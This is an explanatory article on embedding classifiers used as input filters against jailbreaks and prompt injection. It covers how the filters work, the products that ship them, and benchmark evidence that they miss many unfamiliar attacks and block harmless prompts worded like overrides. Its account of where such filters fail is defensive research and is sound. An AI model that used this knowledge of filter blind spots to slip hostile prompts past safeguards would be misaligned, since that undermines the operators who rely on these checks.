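# Robustness of text embedding classifiers used as input filters for large language models

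## What is an embedding filter, and how does it decide?

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to a text input, called a prompt. Organisations that use an LLM to run a chatbot or an email assistant often add an input filter, a program that checks each prompt before it reaches the LLM and either passes it on or blocks it. An embedding filter does this in two stages. First, a text embedding model turns the prompt into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Then a small classifier uses the vector to decide whether to pass or block the prompt. The classifier receives only the vector, so it can't use any information in the prompt that the vector doesn't preserve.

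"Malicious prompt" can mean a harmful request, a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A harmful request openly asks for something the operator forbids, such as instructions for a crime. A jailbreak is an attack on the model's safety training, and *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) uses the word in that sense. A prompt injection is text that tries to override the application developer's instructions. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) calls the injection indirect when the text arrives in a website or file that the application feeds to the model. The difference matters when choosing a filter, because there is no particular reason to expect a detector trained on jailbreaks to stop a bluntly worded harmful request, and a filter that checks only what the user types will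 miss an injection in a website or file.

### From prompt to vector

Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, a small open embedding model, is a useful example because *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes every step. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A transformer, the type of neural network that LLMs also use, then revises each token's vector using the vectors of all the tokens before and after it. After 24 layers of these revisions, each token has one vector of 512 numbers.

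That is still the wrong shape for a classifier, since a prompt of ten tokens yields ten vectors and a prompt of a thousand yields a thousand. Pooling reduces them to one. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses mean pooling, a plain average of the token vectors h₁ to hₙ:

p = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

A learned linear map f stretches the average from 512 numbers to 768, and the model divides the result by its own length:

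e = f(p) / ‖f(p)‖

Every embedding now has length one. Only its direction can carry information, and the natural way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is 1 for unit-length vectors, so their similarity is just the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

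Some embedding models keep only the first or last token's vector, relying on the transformer to summarise the text in it, instead of averaging all the token vectors. For the first EmbeddingGemma model, *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with both of these alternatives and with a pooling step that has its own parameters. Averaging beat all three by a point or less on the benchmark's average over task types.

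### Why nearness means anything

Pooling gives a vector of the right shape but does not guarantee that similar texts get similar vectors. The model must be trained for that. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early example, added pooling to BERT, an older language model, and trained the combination further so that the cosine similarity between two vectors would reflect how similar their texts are in meaning.

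The usual method today is contrastive training. Developers collect matching pairs, such as a question and its answer or a title and the article under it. At each step the model embeds a batch of pairs, and the training procedure nudges its parameters so that each text moves closer to its partner and further from the other texts in the batch. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for a text q with partner k⁺ among candidates kⱼ:

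loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, kⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all candidates, including the partner, and τ (the temperature) is a small positive number that sets how much weight the closest non-matching candidates get. Many training recipes add hard negatives, which are texts that resemble q but don't match it, so that the model can't identify the partner by shared vocabulary alone.

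The training pairs come from tasks like question answering, sentence similarity, code retrieval and web search, which Schechter Vera and colleagues list for the first EmbeddingGemma's early training. None of these is a safety task, so any separation between malicious and harmless prompts in the embedding space is a by-product of training that the classifier has to find.

The loss also depends only on the differences between cosines, not on their absolute level. Adding 0.3 to every cosine in the formula doesn't change the loss, because the extra factor cancels. A partner at 0.8 with a rival at 0.6 is therefore exactly as good as a partner at 0.5 with a rival at 0.3. But a rule like "block anything above 0.7" depends entirely on the absolute level. Apparently for this reason, Schechter Vera and colleagues add small penalties to EmbeddingGemma 2's loss, meant to calibrate scores for tasks that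 use a threshold. With most other embedding models, a cut-off that works on one should not be expected to work on another.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analyse simple linear models and derive cases where cosine similarities are arbitrary because they depend on technical training choices made for other reasons. Contrastive models partly avoid this problem because their training loss includes the cosine. The general warning against trusting cosine similarity blindly still seems right.

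### The rules

Given a unit-length embedding e, a filter needs a score and a threshold t. There are several ways to get the score, and the simplest uses class averages. Take a set of labelled prompts, average the embeddings of the malicious ones to get m, average the harmless ones to get h, and see which is nearer:

score = cos(e, m) − cos(e, h); block if score ≥ t

This method takes almost no computation. It works poorly when malicious prompts form several unrelated clusters, because their average may lie in none of them. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), which describes a complete embedding filter, states as a condition for success that the two averages lie more than some minimum distance apart. That can't be sufficient, because two widely spread groups of points can overlap even when their centres are far apart.

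A vote of the nearest stored examples avoids averaging. The filter keeps a database of labelled embeddings and finds the k most similar to e:

score = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k, with y = +1 for a stored malicious prompt and −1 for a harmless one

Galinkin and Sablotny tested this method with k between 1 and 10. They report that cosine similarity did far better than straight-line distance, which is odd because the two give the same ranking for unit-length vectors, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). Presumably some of their vectors had unequal lengths. The method is attractive because the operator can add new attacks to the database without retraining anything.

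Logistic regression learns one weight per coordinate. With weights w and an offset b, both fitted to labelled prompts, it computes

z = w · e + b; p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)); block if p ≥ t

The second formula maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the prompt is malicious. Both this rule and the class-average rule draw a flat boundary through the embedding space. The class-average score equals e · (m̂ − ĥ), where the hats mark vectors scaled to length one, so it is a linear rule whose weights come from two averages instead of a fit.

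A random forest can draw a boundary that isn't flat. It consists of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single coordinates ("is coordinate 212 above 0.03?") that ends in a verdict. Each tree learns from a random sample of the prompts and considers random subsets of the coordinates, so the trees make different mistakes. The score is the share that vote "malicious":

p = (number of trees voting malicious) / (number of trees); block if p ≥ t

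The best forests in Galinkin and Sablotny's search had 100 trees, each at most 20 tests deep.

The evidence is mixed on whether a flat boundary is enough to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Ayub and Majumdar projected embeddings from three models down to two dimensions, saw no clear separation between the two groups, and concluded that tree-based methods would suit the problem better. Their forests did beat logistic regression on all three models' embeddings. But the two main axes of their linear projection captured only about a quarter of the variation, so a flat boundary could easily exist in the full space without showing in the plot. Ahmed and colleagues, using other data and another embedding model, found that logistic regression came within about two points of their best tree-based classifier. Whether a flat boundary is enough probably depends more on the data than on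 any general property of malicious prompts.

### Who uses which

The random forest is in commercial use. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists one model-based jailbreak detector, a random forest on embeddings from Snowflake's arctic-embed-m-long model. The forest takes a vector of 768 numbers as input, according to NVIDIA's model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, which cites Galinkin and Sablotny's paper as its reference. NVIDIA's catalogue entry (2025) lists the embedding model and the forest as separate components and gives the purpose as scanning prompts before they go to an LLM. The operator gets back a yes or no and a score between −1 and 1, where positive means jailbreak, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started with JailbreakDetect*.

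Kong, which makes gateway software for LLM traffic, offers a similarity rule that uses no trained classifier. Under its *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, the operator writes a list of forbidden prompts, a list of allowed ones, or both. The gateway embeds the incoming message and blocks it if it is close enough to a forbidden entry. An allow list makes the filter much stricter, because the gateway then also blocks any message that isn't similar to an allowed entry. A customer-service bot with an allow list would reject requests for poems as well as attacks. A message that matches both lists is blocked. By default the gateway checks only the user's latest message, so to check for attacks spread over several turns, the operator has to include the rest of the conversation. An example configuration in Kong's *Allow and deny messages using Valkey* uses an OpenAI embedding model and cosine distance.

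### Drift from a clean reference

All the rules so far need somebody to say what an attack, or at least a forbidden prompt, looks like. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, try to do with less. Their method, ZEDD, compares a suspect text x with a clean version x′ of the same text and measures how far the embedding f has moved:

drift(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

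An email's embedding should change a lot when a hidden instruction is added, but only slightly between harmless versions of the email.

ZEDD sets its threshold without attack labels. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the drift scores of a large batch, assuming that the curve with lower scores represents clean texts and the other injected texts. The starting threshold is the drift score at which the two curves, weighted by their sizes, have equal height. A search then adjusts the threshold while keeping no more than 3% of the estimated clean curve above it. If the fit fails, ZEDD looks for peaks and valleys in a smoothed histogram instead.

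Calling ZEDD "zero-shot" is an overstatement, because Sekar and colleagues first fine-tune the embedding model on pairs labelled "similar" or "not similar", and the "not similar" pairs are exactly those with an injection. The search also aims to flag about half of all texts. That target suits their test, where half of the 51,603 pairs were injected, but an operator's inbox won't have the same proportion. The 3% cap applies only to the estimated curve, and with Llama 3 as the embedding model, ZEDD flagged 5.5% of the clean pairs.

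In the experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the clean version of each injected email by rewriting it without the attack. A live system would need a clean version of every incoming email, and having an LLM write it would use up the time and money the filter was supposed to save. The approach fits better where a trusted original exists, such as a template that users fill in.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding model produces three numbers for each text instead of 768. The operator has two malicious examples, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two harmless ones, (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). All four vectors have length one. The malicious average is (0.7, 0.7, 0) and the harmless average is (0.7, 0, 0.7).

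A new prompt has the embedding (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Its cosine similarity is 0.94 with the malicious average and 0.71 with the harmless one, a difference of about 0.24, so a filter with a threshold of zero blocks it. A vote of the three nearest examples also classifies it as malicious, two to one. The similarity with the harmless average is still high because all these vectors have a large first coordinate. Embeddings from real models also tend to point in a similar direction.

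Suppose training a logistic regression produced the weights (0, 4, −4) and the offset −1. Then z = 4 · 2/3 − 4 · 1/3 − 1 = 0.33, and p = 0.58. This is just above the threshold of 0.5, so the filter blocks the prompt again.

Here the class-average rule tests whether the second coordinate exceeds the third, and logistic regression tests whether it does so by at least 0.25. Both rules rank all possible prompts in the same order but use different thresholds, so a prompt whose second coordinate exceeds its third by 0.2 is blocked by one and passed by the other.

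An example with ten test prompts helps show where to set the threshold for p. The five malicious prompts, including the one above, score 0.95, 0.88, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.22. The five harmless ones score 0.64, 0.41, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Malicious prompts blocked | Malicious prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
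| 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The share of malicious prompts that the filter blocks is its true positive rate, which many papers call recall. The share of harmless prompts that it blocks is its false positive rate, and the share of malicious prompts that it misses is its false negative rate. In this example, lowering the threshold enough to catch the last attack also blocks three of the five harmless prompts. No threshold classifies all ten prompts correctly, because the scores of harmless and malicious prompts overlap, and only a score that separates them better could fix this.

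AUC measures how well the score separates malicious prompts from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten prompts form 25 malicious–harmless pairs, and the malicious prompt scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.84. A high AUC does not guarantee that a filter works well in use, because the operator still has to pick one threshold. Ahmed and colleagues chose 0.25 after looking at validation data, well below the 0.5 that a programmer might use by default.

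Precision, the share of blocked prompts that are malicious, needs more care than the other measures because it depends on how much of the traffic is malicious. More than half of the prompts in Ahmed and colleagues' test set were harmful. In a service where only 100 of every 100,000 prompts are malicious, a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would block 95 attacks and 999 harmless prompts. Fewer than one in eleven blocks would be justified, even if both rates were the same as in the laboratory. An operator therefore has good reason to start with something like the mode Kong offers for new rules, which logs matches without blocking them, and to check the log for false positives before turning on blocking.

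### Guard models, activation probes and the case for embeddings

A guard model does the same job with a single large language model, trained as a whole to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the familiar example. Because training adjusts every layer, the model can in principle learn to pick out whatever separates attacks from ordinary text. An embedding filter normally uses its embedding model without further training.

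An activation probe is also a small classifier, but it reads a language model's internal state, sometimes that of the LLM being protected, instead of a separate text embedding. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) probes the answer rather than the prompt. It uses the final-layer state that the LLM already computes as it writes, so obtaining the vector takes no extra computation. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a probe for inputs, which compares a model's internal state with stored examples by a nearest-neighbour vote. Its experiments also show that mean pooling does not always work. On text, averaging the states over all positions pushed the false positive rate above 80%, while using the last token's state was workable. Embedding models are trained with their pooling step in place, but an ordinary language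 model is not trained to make its average state meaningful.

The most common argument for embedding filters is speed. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues on a modest graphics processor, the embedding typically took about 35 milliseconds and the fastest classifier another 2, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. The embedding takes nearly all the time, so choosing a simpler classifier saves little once the slow classifiers are ruled out. Some requests took much longer than is typical. Even with the fastest classifier, one in a hundred took at least 285 milliseconds through the full pipeline.

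Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* that transformer-based guards cost 45 to 80 times as much per request as a simple linear classifier on an ordinary processor. Their linear classifiers use word frequencies and need no embedding model, so the cost of an embedding filter should fall between the two. If an application already embeds its prompts for search, it can reuse the vectors, and the classifier is then almost free. An embedding filter improves privacy only if the embedding model runs in-house. Kong's gateway, for example, sends the text to an outside embedding provider by default.

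A final advantage is that nobody has to retrain the embedding model. Fitting a logistic regression or a random forest to a few thousand labelled vectors is quick, and the operator can repeat it whenever new attacks appear. Galinkin and Sablotny suspect that leaving the embedding model unchanged also improves accuracy, because their detectors did better on most of their test sets than detectors built by fine-tuning the whole network. They left a controlled comparison for future work. However, if the embedding model gives an attack and a harmless prompt nearly the same vector, refitting the classifier will not separate them.

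## How accurate are these filters on familiar and on new prompts?

An embedding filter often separates attacks from harmless text well when tested on held-out prompts from the same collections as its training data. It does much worse on prompts from a new collection, where it can look nearly useless, and the drop is largest at the low false positive rates that operators can tolerate. All the results below come from fixed test sets, with no attacker who studies the filter and adapts to it, so they are closer to a best case than a worst case.

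### Two early studies

In 2024, Ayub and Majumdar collected 467,057 different prompts, 24% of them malicious, and set aside a random fifth for testing. Their best combination, a random forest on OpenAI embeddings, reached an AUC of 0.764. Logistic regression on the same embeddings reached 0.637. These scores are low for an easy test. The random split put prompts from the same sources in both the training and test sets, and one source supplied 97% of the prompts they started with.

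They also give the forest an F1 of 0.867. F1 combines precision P and recall R (the true positive rate) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It lies close to the lower of the two, so a filter needs both to score well.

If the forest's precision and recall of 0.87 were for malicious prompts alone, its AUC would be at least 0.83, but the published AUC is 0.764. The figures agree if precision and recall are averages over both classes, weighted by class size, and the AUC was computed from the forest's yes-or-no outputs instead of its scores. In that case, the forest blocked roughly 56% of malicious prompts and 4% of harmless ones, and an AUC computed from its scores would probably be higher than 0.764. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and Ayub and Majumdar do not state it.

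F1 can also mislead in other ways. One ready-made detector in the same comparison has an F1 of 0.860 but an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level. This can happen because F1 depends on which class counts as positive and how common that class is. With 76% harmless prompts, a detector that passed every prompt would have an F1 of 0.867 if "harmless" were the positive class.

Galinkin and Sablotny used three datasets to test their random forest, which takes Snowflake embeddings as input. On the held-out part of their own data, it had an F1 of 0.83 and blocked 78% of jailbreaks and 0.9% of other prompts. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places, its F1 was 0.96. On ToxicChat, which contains some jailbreaks among many other undesirable prompts, its F1 was 0.28 and it missed 81% of the jailbreaks.

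Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three. However, they credit it to Shen and colleagues (2024), the same work they credit for 16,545 of the roughly 18,000 prompts in their training data. They describe removing duplicates within that data but no check against JailbreakHub. The forest also did better on a supposedly outside benchmark than on its own held-out data, which is suspicious. The 0.96 is therefore best read as a result on familiar prompts, possibly including some the forest trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) looks for this kind of overlap in the training data of other detectors.

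ToxicChat is the more informative test. Galinkin and Sablotny found slightly fewer real jailbreaks in it than are labeled, but that can't explain the Snowflake forest's miss rate of 81%. On the same labels, Meta's PromptGuard, a small guard model, missed 19% of the jailbreaks and blocked 2% of the other prompts. A second forest, trained on the same prompts as the Snowflake forest but with an NVIDIA embedding model, missed 30% and blocked 4.6%. The Snowflake forest blocked only 0.24% of the other prompts, so some of its misses may have come from a threshold that was too high for the new data. Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate can distinguish poor scores from a poorly chosen threshold, which F1 can't do.

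### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compare accuracy on familiar and new prompts. Their filter is very simple. It passes embeddings from BGE-small, a small open embedding model they left unchanged, to a logistic regression classifier. They trained the classifier on 694 prompts, 504 malicious and 190 harmless. The prompts came from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests; JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar themes; and Deepset, a set of prompt injections.

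They then tested the filter on held-out prompts from those collections and on three unfamiliar sets:

- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from a benchmark by Qualifire
- 339 injections from a collection by the user r1char9 and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks

Akinrele and Gowda did not use any prompts from the unfamiliar sets for training or for choosing the threshold. For comparison, they trained three other detectors on the same 694 prompts. One was a logistic regression on counts of words and two-word phrases, with more weight on those that are rare in the collection. The other two were small guard models fine-tuned from RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT. Each cell below gives the AUC and then the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%,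 averaged over three random splits of the training collections.

| Test set | Embedding filter | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.93 / 51% | 0.90 / 28% | 0.98 / 55% | 0.99 / 74% |
| HarmBench and Alpaca | 0.83 / 19% | 0.67 / 11% | 0.87 / 44% | 0.85 / 34% |
| Qualifire | 0.80 / 6% | 0.74 / 4% | 0.84 / 10% | 0.82 / 10% |
| r1char9 and NotInject | 0.65 / 1% | 0.92 / 23% | 0.83 / 11% | 0.88 / 35% |

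The embedding filter's AUC falls from 0.93 on the familiar set to 0.83 on HarmBench and Alpaca. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of attacks it catches falls from 51% to 19%. AUC is the true positive rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. A filter can therefore lose nearly all its detection in the only range an operator would use while its AUC hardly changes. On Qualifire, for example, the AUC is only about 0.02 lower than on HarmBench and Alpaca, but the filter catches a third as large a share of attacks.

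A looser threshold recovers some of the loss. On HarmBench and Alpaca, the filter caught 41% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5% and 53% at 10%, but few services could accept blocking one harmless prompt in ten.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, and 1% of 40 is less than one prompt, so the 51% is the detection rate with no false positives. Its standard deviation across the three splits was 13 points. On HarmBench and Alpaca, a 1% false positive rate allows the filter to flag three of the 384 harmless prompts. The direction of the change is clear, but the results are too imprecise to distinguish a true rate of 19% from one of 25%.

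The detection rates at exactly 1% false positives are also optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda set the threshold using the test set's own labels, which an operator facing new traffic can't do. When they instead chose the threshold beforehand on familiar validation data, the embedding filter classified 72% of prompts correctly on HarmBench and Alpaca, where guessing would give 50%. On Qualifire it also got 72%, compared with 68% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the higher AUC there, meaning it ranked the new prompts better, but the threshold chosen on familiar data was poorly placed for separating them.

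Both guard models beat the embedding filter on all four test sets, by AUC and by detection at 1%. This counts against Galinkin and Sablotny's suspicion that leaving the embedding model unchanged improves accuracy, though the comparison isn't controlled because the guard models start from different networks. The 694 prompts were enough to fine-tune a whole network, although one might have expected to need more.

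The embedding filter beats word counts on three of the four sets. Its advantage is largest on HarmBench and Alpaca, where the attacks use different words from those in training. Majhi and colleagues tested word-count classifiers in that situation, training them on four collections of jailbreaks and testing them on five others. The best classifier came within a point of a fine-tuned guard model's F1 on familiar data, but every one fell below 0.43 on the five new collections. Since 97% of that test set was malicious, an F1 so low can only come from missed attacks, and the classifiers confidently passed 72% of the attacks. The words in the new attacks were missing from the training data, so they carried almost no weight. Embeddings should be less vulnerable, because an unfamiliar word still gets a vector near those of its synonyms.

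### Harmless prompts with suspicious wording

The order reverses in the last row of the table, where word counts reach an AUC of 0.92 and the embedding filter falls to 0.65. At a 1% false positive rate, the embedding filter catches 1.4% of the attacks, compared with 1% for random scoring.

Much of this test's difficulty comes from its harmless half. Li and Liu built NotInject in 2024 to find out whether detectors block harmless prompts merely because they contain words common in prompt injections, such as "ignore" or "system". For example, a programmer might ask how to make a tool ignore certain system files. An embedding model is trained to place texts on similar subjects close together, so its training does not teach it to separate such requests cleanly from injections. The classifier here also had few injections to learn from, since two of its three training collections contain none.

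Akinrele and Gowda attribute the success of word counts to regularities in this benchmark, and suggest that the attacks contain explicit override vocabulary that simple counts can pick out. But when they gave the word-count classifier extra features that flag override phrases, references to system prompts and similar cues, its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.78, and detection at 1% false positives fell from 23% to 1%. If override vocabulary separated the two halves of the benchmark, flagging it should have helped. The plain word counts probably picked up some other difference between the r1char9 and NotInject collections, which might not exist in an operator's traffic. The AUC of 0.92 is therefore no reason to replace an embedding filter with word counts.

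Filters other than embedding classifiers also raise false alarms of this kind. Akinrele and Gowda tested the prompt-injection scanner from LLM Guard, an open-source security toolkit, without retraining it. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 33% of attacks on Qualifire, more than any other detector they compared, but only 0.3% on r1char9 and NotInject.

Guard models differ widely in how often they block the prompts in NotInject, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) groups by how many suspicious words they contain. Granite blocked 1.8% (2 of 113) of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% (12 of 113) of those with three. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the prompts with one and 3.5% of those with three. ShieldGemma blocked nothing in any group, which is a good result only if it also catches attacks, because a detector that never blocks anything would get the same score.

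NotInject's creators acknowledge that it may understate how often filters block harmless prompts, because they built its prompts around a list of trigger words and real users write about a wider range of subjects. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) adds harmless prompts, selected by topic from public collections, and finds that filters block some of these too. Operators whose users discuss software, security or language models should test a filter on those users' prompts before trusting a false positive rate measured on general instructions.

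### Leaving one dataset out

Akinrele and Gowda's three unfamiliar sets each change the attacks and the harmless prompts together, so it's hard to tell which change did the damage. Three sets are also a small sample of what a filter might meet. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is more systematic. Given K labelled datasets D₁ to D_K, the tester trains a classifier on all of them except Dᵢ, tests it on Dᵢ, and repeats this until every dataset has had its turn:

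resultᵢ = performance on Dᵢ of a classifier trained on all datasets except Dᵢ

Ordinary cross-validation pools all the datasets and splits the combined prompts at random. Every test prompt therefore closely resembles prompts in the training data, with the same formatting, the same typical length and often the same template.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared ordinary cross-validation with testing on datasets left out of training, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The detector was an activation probe, not an embedding filter: a logistic regression on the final-layer state of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when one dataset at a time was left out. With three other language models, the AUC dropped by between 0.080 and 0.165.

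At an AUC of 0.996, a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one 4 times in 1,000. At 0.912, this happens 88 times in 1,000, which is 22 times as often.

Accuracy also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For the six datasets with an official test portion, Fomin compared accuracy on that portion with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 97% for one dataset and from 95% to 69% for another. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 91% of the first and 43% of the second when each was left out of training. Among harmless texts, the probe wrongly blocked 17% of the emails in the Enron corpus but only 0.4% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset.

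These tests still help the probe, because related datasets stay in its training data. When Fomin removed both AdvBench and HarmBench, leaving no training dataset devoted to harmful requests, the share of prompts from those two datasets that the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%. The catch rate for an entirely new kind of attack should be closer to 45%.

### Dataset shortcuts

A likely reason for the gap is that the classifier learns to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets in Fomin's test are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so for prompts from these datasets, identifying the source is enough to predict the label. If nearly all the emails in the training data are harmless ones from Enron, the classifier can learn to treat emails as safe. It may then miss indirect injections in an email assistant, where they arrive in emails.

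The model's internal state contains the information needed for such a shortcut. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the internal state, and 96.6% of the time using a sparse version of that state, which represents it as many features, with only a few active at once. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

Shortcuts may not cause the whole gap. Fomin identified 14 sparse features whose usefulness depended on the dataset, and removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The gap also persists in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, where knowing the dataset isn't enough to determine the label. It averaged 12.5 points of accuracy across five such datasets.

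Fomin tried to remove the dataset information more thoroughly by deleting the 16 directions in the probe's input that best distinguished the datasets. This lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points on average, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The results varied widely, with accuracy rising 21 points on one set of email injections and falling 34 points on a set of injections in tool outputs. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack, so a simple deletion removes some of both. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including reweighting the datasets and training against a dataset classifier, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

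The headline AUC pools the scores from all the left-out datasets, because an AUC needs both malicious and harmless prompts and Fomin could not compute one for each single-class dataset. The pooled scores come from different classifiers, each trained on a different selection of data. A score of 0.4 may be high for one classifier and unremarkable for another, so pooling can lower the AUC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The effect could be substantial, since the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. But a shift in scale does as much harm as a bad ranking when an operator uses a single fixed threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter version of the test that accounts for this by fixing one threshold at a low false positive rate and checking whether it still works on each left-out dataset.

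The testing method applies without change to embedding filters, because it needs only labelled datasets and a classifier that takes little compute to retrain. Embeddings also cluster by dataset, so a classifier trained on them can use a prompt's dataset as a shortcut. Fomin found an average similarity of 0.635 between embeddings of prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 for prompts from different datasets.

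Fomin did not run the leave-one-dataset-out test on embeddings, so the gap may be a different size for embedding classifiers. They might do worse, because an activation probe reads the state of a language model that has had safety training and may already represent a request as something to refuse, whereas a general embedding model has had no such training. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested this idea on models that take both images and text. On a type of attack left out of training, classifiers on embeddings from FLAVA, a separate general-purpose model, did worse than detectors that read the protected model's internal state. This evidence is limited to one embedding model in a different setting. In Akinrele and Gowda's more direct test, the embedding filter's AUC fell by 11 to 29 points on the unfamiliar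 sets.

### Training the embedding model for the task

If an unchanged embedding model doesn't separate malicious prompts from harmless ones well enough, one option is to fine-tune it. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, do this with pairs of labelled prompts. The training aims to place two malicious prompts, or two harmless ones, close together and a mixed pair further apart.

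They compare two decision rules on the resulting embeddings. One is logistic regression. The other uses prototypes, and it repairs the weakness of the class-average rule, which fails when malicious prompts form several unrelated clusters. A clustering algorithm divides the malicious examples into between 4 and 12 groups, does the same for the harmless ones, and stores the centre of each group as a prototype. For a new prompt, let a be the distance to the nearest malicious prototype and b the distance to the nearest harmless one, with distance defined as one minus cosine similarity. The score is

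p = 1 / (1 + exp((a − b)/T))

where T controls how sharply the score reacts to the difference. A prompt needs to resemble only one known kind of attack to get a high score.

The filters perform very well on familiar data. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.99 on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two benchmarks of malicious and harmless prompts, and 0.89 on BeaverTails, which consists of questions with answers. Prototypes scored within two points of logistic regression on all three. Fine-tuning had raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 4 to 13 points and that of prototypes by 9 to 18, depending on the benchmark.

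Qiu and Li then applied the detectors trained on each of four benchmarks (the fourth contains conversations with enciphered attacks) to the other three. Over these 12 transfers, the mean AUC was 0.764 for logistic regression and 0.769 for prototypes. These means overstate accuracy on new prompts, because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompt texts, and the transfers between them have AUCs of about 0.97 or 0.98. Without those two transfers, the means are 0.72 and 0.73.

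With the old thresholds, logistic regression blocked 47% of harmless items on average and missed 17% of malicious ones. Prototypes blocked 33% and missed 26%. The two methods have similar AUCs, so this difference reflects a different trade-off more than a better detector. In the worst case, logistic regression trained on the enciphered conversations blocked 91% of the harmless items in BeaverTails.

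Some of these transfers are unfair tests. BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer, so the same question can be safe in one entry and unsafe in another, and a detector trained only on prompts hasn't been trained to judge answers. But the pattern agrees with the other studies. Fine-tuning on one collection teaches the embedding model what separates malicious from harmless prompts in that collection, and only part of this holds elsewhere. Qiu and Li don't report transfers with the original embedding model, so it remains unclear whether fine-tuning makes a filter better or worse on new data.

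### How many blocked prompts are attacks?

With attacks as rare as in the earlier example, even a false positive rate of 1% produces mostly unjustified blocks. If π is the share of all prompts that are malicious, then in general

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In each of Akinrele and Gowda's test sets, at least half the prompts are malicious. Real traffic is mostly harmless, as they note without giving a figure, so suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

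If the embedding filter performed as it did on HarmBench and Alpaca, it would catch 19 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts and miss the other 81. It would also block 999 harmless prompts, as before, so about 2% of the 1,018 blocked prompts would be attacks.

With the detection rate from Qualifire, about 6 of 1,005 blocks would be justified. With the 51% detection rate from the familiar set, about 5% of blocks would be justified, and even with the 95% from the earlier example, only 9% would be, because the 999 false alarms remain. At this base rate, reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching additional attacks does. For example, Galinkin and Sablotny's Snowflake forest caught about as large a share of attacks on ToxicChat as the filter above, but it blocked only 0.24% of the other prompts. At the base rate used here, about 7% of its blocks would be justified.

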